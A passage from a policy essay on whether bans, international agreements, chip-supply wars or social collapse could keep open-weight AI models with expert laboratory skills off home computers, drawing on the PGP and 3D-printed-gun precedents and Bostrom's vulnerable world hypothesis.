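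A government could also make it a crime to keep the weights of a banned model. Companies and universities would probably delete their copies, and prosecutors could charge someone for having the weights before that person did anything worse. Finding everyone else's copies would be nearly impossible, because nobody has a complete list of who holds them, the model can run offline, and a small one fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. People with bad intentions would want to keep their copies. Police would have to search private homes and computers on an enormous scale, and anyone who still had a copy could replace all the ones the police destroyed.

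### Encryption and printable guns

Governments have tried to control copyable technology before. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a program that let anyone encrypt their email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. US law treated strong encryption as a munition that people needed a licence to export. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Supporters printed PGP's source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned them to rebuild the program. The US government lifted most of these controls in 2000.

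The controls did delay strong encryption for ordinary people. Software companies put weaker encryption in the versions of their web browsers sold abroad. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the weak encryption, which let attackers break into supposedly secure connections. Throughout the controls, the people the government worried about most, who were willing to make an effort, could get strong encryption.

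Governments could stop the first release of a frontier AI model more easily than that of the encryption program PGP, because only a few companies can build such a model, whereas a single programmer could write PGP. After the release, stopping copies from spreading would be as hard as it was with PGP.

In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published plans for a plastic gun that people could make with a 3D printer. The State Department had the files taken off the group's website within days, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies stayed up on file-sharing sites. Governments could still regulate the guns themselves. The equivalent in biology is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which works even if everyone has the model.

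### Agreement between countries

An international agreement would need few members at first, because almost all the leading open models come from China and the United States. Violations would be easy to detect, since nobody can publish weights in secret. But by the time other governments noticed, people would already have the model, so the agreement would have to deter developers and governments from breaking it.

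MacCarthy suggests that the United States should allow only AI models that meet its safety rules into its market, whether open or closed, foreign or American. This would give China a reason to negotiate. It would put more pressure on a company like Moonshot, which also sells access to its models, than on a developer that wanted only to spread its weights as widely as possible.

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Neither report mentions a limit on open weights.

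Other countries might not want a ban on open models. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it relies on. A government that runs open models on its own computers doesn't need permission from an American or Chinese company, and it might see a ban as a way for the two leading countries to keep everyone else dependent on them.

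The agreement would also need more members over time. Training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing each year, so more countries will be able to train one that passes the expert threshold. The agreement might need only two governments in 2027 but twenty by 2035.

### What a delay is worth

Delaying the release of weights delays home use by less, because home computers and methods for shrinking models keep improving in the meantime. Suppose a closed model passes the threshold at the end of 2028. If open models trail closed ones by four months and home models trail them by 12, an open model would pass it in April 2029 and a home model at the end of that year. Now suppose governments hold back the open model until the end of 2031, a delay of 32 months. By then, people might need only a few months to make a version that runs at home, or no time at all if the developer also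 released a small version. Home use would arrive 24 to 28 months later than without the rule.

A two-year delay could still matter a great deal. Greenblatt estimates that each year without open models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would save about 100,000 lives on average, before subtracting the good that such models would do. Even a short delay can allow a defense to be in place before a model is released. If an open model would otherwise pass the threshold in April 2027, and it were held back for a year, the new American rules on DNA orders would take full effect that October, before its release.

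But a general ban on strong open models would also make the farmer, the school and the clinic wait. If the ban began in 2027 and no model passed the threshold until 2035, they would lose eight years of help, and the ban would not have kept expert laboratory help from anyone in that time. A rule that applied only to models that failed a test would avoid most of this loss. However, the best test so far, a trial with real beginners, takes much longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones. Regulators would have to act on weaker evidence or make developers wait for the trial.

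## Whether social collapse could prevent it

Social collapse could permanently prevent people from having expert AI laboratory help on a home computer only if it ended industrial society before a good enough model could run on one. Milder disasters would slow the development of new models, but people could keep using the ones they had already downloaded. A collapse severe enough to end the use of local models would also end most of the laboratory work they could help with.

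| Disruption | Does frontier training stop? | Do existing weights survive? | Does hardware to run them survive? | Can a laboratory get supplies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment bust | No, but it slows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| War that halts advanced chip production | It slows and may stall | Yes | Yes, but replacements become scarce | Mostly, at higher prices |
| Years without reliable trade or power | Yes | Small models almost certainly, the largest ones perhaps | Some of it, for years | Only for simple work |
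| Lasting loss of industrial society | Yes | For some decades | Less and less of it | Hardly at all |

No society that relied on computers has gone through a worldwide breakdown of trade and power, so the answers for the two deepest disruptions are based on reasoning without data.

### A bust or a war over chips

If investors lost faith in AI, developers would train fewer and smaller models, but the data centers would still be there. After the dot-com crash of 2000, many telecommunications companies went bankrupt, and other companies bought their fiber-optic cables cheaply and kept using them. AI chips would probably be resold cheaply too, which could lower the cost of running a large open model.

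A bust would delay the home expert most if it came before closed models passed the expert threshold. Suppose again that the threshold is 28 ECI points above today's best model. At 14 points a year, closed models would reach it in late 2028. If a bust halved that pace, they would reach it in late 2030, and the home expert would also come about two years later. The delay could be longer if developers could no longer afford to give their best models away.

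A war over Taiwan would do more damage. Factories there make about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind AI needs, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put Taiwan's share of high-end chips at 97% (徐, 2026, *美財長點名台灣！全球97%高階晶片在台製造 示警戰略脆弱性*). The two figures may cover slightly different chips. One company, TSMC, makes over 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026).

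An attacker might not have to damage the factories. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned in July that cutting off Taiwan's energy could devastate the world economy. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the concern, though the ministry would want to reassure the country's customers.

Even then, developers could keep training models on the chips they already had. They would have to divide a fixed supply between training and serving customers, so progress would depend more on better methods. Home users would keep their graphics cards but pay more to replace them. TSMC makes the chips in NVIDIA's newest gaming cards, but Samsung made those in the older RTX 3090, so factories elsewhere could still make some useful hardware.

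Laboratories would probably suffer more from disrupted shipping than from the lack of advanced chips. TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan's Chip Industry by the Numbers* reports that Taiwan doesn't make most of the world's chips, and ordinary laboratory equipment can generally use older ones.

The world is also becoming a little less dependent on Taiwan for advanced chips. The research firm TrendForce expects the United States to have about 28% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, according to SemiMedia. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, although the Stimson Center expects most advanced chips to keep coming from Taiwan for the foreseeable future. A war in 2031 would therefore slow AI somewhat less than one in 2027.

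### Years without reliable trade or power

Frontier training would stop in a long breakdown, because the largest data centers use as much electricity as a city and need a steady supply of spare parts. A home computer needs far less. NVIDIA rates its RTX 5090 graphics card at 575 watts, and a computer with one might draw 800 watts while a model is answering. A 400-watt solar panel that gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun a day produces 1.6 kilowatt-hours, enough for two hours of answers. With a good battery, the same panel could run a 60-watt laptop almost around the clock.

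A laboratory is harder to keep running. An ultra-cold freezer, which many biology laboratories rely on, can use 10 kilowatt-hours a day or more, at least six times what that panel produces. An ordinary kitchen freezer uses only about one, but its contents would still run out. Many biological supplies expire, and people can't make most of them at home. The few companies that make synthetic DNA also depend on specialized suppliers.

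Someone could easily have a working AI adviser but no laboratory supplies. Simple work would remain possible the longest. The farmer could still compare crops on small plots and do crude soil tests, and would probably value the advice more than before the collapse.

The computers would gradually wear out too. The high prices of used RTX 3090s suggest that buyers expect six-year-old cards to keep working, but any estimate of how long the computers would last without spare parts is a guess. If a million machines could run a given model at the start and a tenth of those still working failed each year, about 350,000 would be left after ten years and 42,000 after thirty. People could keep more of them running by combining parts from broken machines.

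### How many copies would survive

Nobody knows how many copies of popular weights exist, but download counts give a rough idea. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of them.

A download in these figures is any request for a model's files. Automated systems that fetch the same model repeatedly inflate the total, and a company that downloads a model once and copies it to thousands of machines adds only one download.

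By August, Alibaba put Qwen's downloads at more than 3 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that this took six months, but CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives the figure as the total so far across all platforms, which fits the other figures better. If just one download in a thousand left a lasting copy, about 3 million copies of Qwen models would exist. People have also published many altered versions, most of which keep much of what the original learned. Constellation Research quotes a count of 151,448 such versions on Hugging Face, about half of Alibaba's own figure.

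Most of these copies are of small models. About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the best models that can run on one gaming card. Downloads are also concentrated in a few models. Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular models received 49.6% of all downloads on its site, while about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each.

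The largest models are more vulnerable, because few people keep a 1,560 GB file at home and most copies are probably in data centers. But only one copy has to survive. If 1,000 people had copies and each copy had an independent 1% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be over 99.99%. In a real collapse the losses wouldn't be independent, since one long blackout could affect thousands of copies at once. Someone would also have to find a surviving copy and have a machine that could run it.

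### Models as an emergency library

Some people already keep models for this purpose. Willison (2025) carries a USB stick with a few open-weight models in case civilization ever needs rebuilding, and compares them to "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet*, written for a part of Louisiana that prepares for disasters every year, recommends packing an open model on a flash drive with the water filter and matches. The blog post *Offline intelligence* (mdh) argues for a home model that runs on solar power, since few people know how to purify water or set a broken bone.

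None of this is evidence that such a model would work well in an emergency. The journalist who wrote the article Willison quotes about the USB stick tried a 1-billion-parameter model on an old iPhone and found that it constantly made things up. A wrong answer about drinking water could be fatal, and the person asking would have nobody to check it with.

Books would make up for some of this weakness. A 64 GB stick has room for a 16 GB model and more than 40,000 books of plain text, so the model could find the right page and the person could read it. Flash drives left without power for years slowly lose their contents, so someone would have to recopy the files occasionally. Printing the most important pages while the computer still worked would be safer.

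### How likely a deep enough collapse is

If people lost the ability to make computers and never regained it, the last working machines would probably fail within decades. A disk holding a model's weights might outlast every computer that could read it. People couldn't pass the weights on by word of mouth, as they can a recipe, because nobody can memorize billions of numbers.

Such a collapse would prevent the forecast from coming true only if it happened before the home expert arrived. The chance of this is probably small, though there is no good way to measure it. For illustration, a one-in-1,000 chance each year of permanently losing industrial society would come to about 1% over ten years and 3% over thirty. Busts and regional wars are much more common, but they would only delay the home expert's arrival. A collapse followed by recovery would also only delay it, perhaps by centuries.

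### Whether the technology could cause the collapse

Widespread access to destructive technology could also cause a collapse, rather than be prevented by one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

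Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, which describes the world today, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries can't reliably solve their most serious shared problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

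He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

Widely available expertise is most relevant to what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that this small group would make devastation extremely likely. His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive each use has to be. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would belong to the group, or over 8,000 people worldwide. If only one in 500 of them could finish a long home project, that would leave about 16. Sixteen local attacks wouldn't devastate civilization by his definition, but a single attack that could kill billions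 would be enough.

A laboratory expert on a home computer might not be a black ball. Greenblatt estimates 100,000 deaths a year from open models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. One disaster that killed 1.2 billion people every 12,000 years would have the same average toll. The expected loss is huge, but a disaster that rare is far from "extremely likely". A model past the expert threshold could be more dangerous than the ones Greenblatt had in mind, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

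Downloaded models that helped cause such a collapse might still be usable afterward, because a pandemic would kill people but leave their computers intact. Bostrom notes that the world could remain vulnerable after losing much of its technology, for example if finished nuclear weapons outlasted the ability to make new ones. Downloaded models would be a less lasting danger than such weapons, because they need electricity and a working computer to run, and a biological attacker would still need supplies.

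### The cost of watching everyone

Bostrom argues that a general defense against Type-1 technologies would require states to stop almost anyone who started preparing to cause mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. People could no longer use local models privately, because the cameras would record what they typed and what appeared on their screens.

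Bostrom calculates that the system would take less than 1% of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person per year. For today's population, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year. But the $140 is his assumption about how far the price might fall, not an estimate from a working system. The figure also leaves out the cost of handling mistakes. If one person in 10,000 set off a false alarm each day, officers would have to review about 800,000 cases daily.

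The political harm could be much greater. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and suppress unpopular beliefs. In an interview with UnHerd, he counted a surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow as an existential risk. *Democratising Risk* warns more generally of "response risk", the danger that measures against existential threats do more harm than good. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests protecting privacy by using AI monitors and wiping their memories. That might prevent some abuses, but a government that controlled the system could stop wiping the memories.

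In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop, because totalitarian rule radicalizes its victims. The effect is named after a character in a Liu Cixin novel who turns against humanity after suffering in the Cultural Revolution. The idea is plausible, but a novel can't show how common such people are. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. But a detailed map of dangerous technologies could help someone who wanted to use them.

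Others doubt that surveillance is necessary or would work. In a discussion of the essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its author argued that very good vaccines or protective equipment could stop a pandemic without surveillance, and that a state able to watch everyone might not use that power to protect them. One critic replied that if protective equipment were enough, the technology wouldn't be a black ball by Bostrom's definition. Another pointed out that a defense might be invented but not be ready everywhere in time. Several said, correctly, that Bostrom analyzes total surveillance without recommending it all things considered, though his paper does call the hypothesis a reason in its favor.

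Bostrom also lists more modest measures, such as outbreak monitoring, better air filtration and background checks for some laboratory workers. He would rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA than let anyone buy a machine to do it. He warns that such measures cover only some of the dangers and may not work forever. But they would let people use an AI laboratory expert at home without having to wear a camera.
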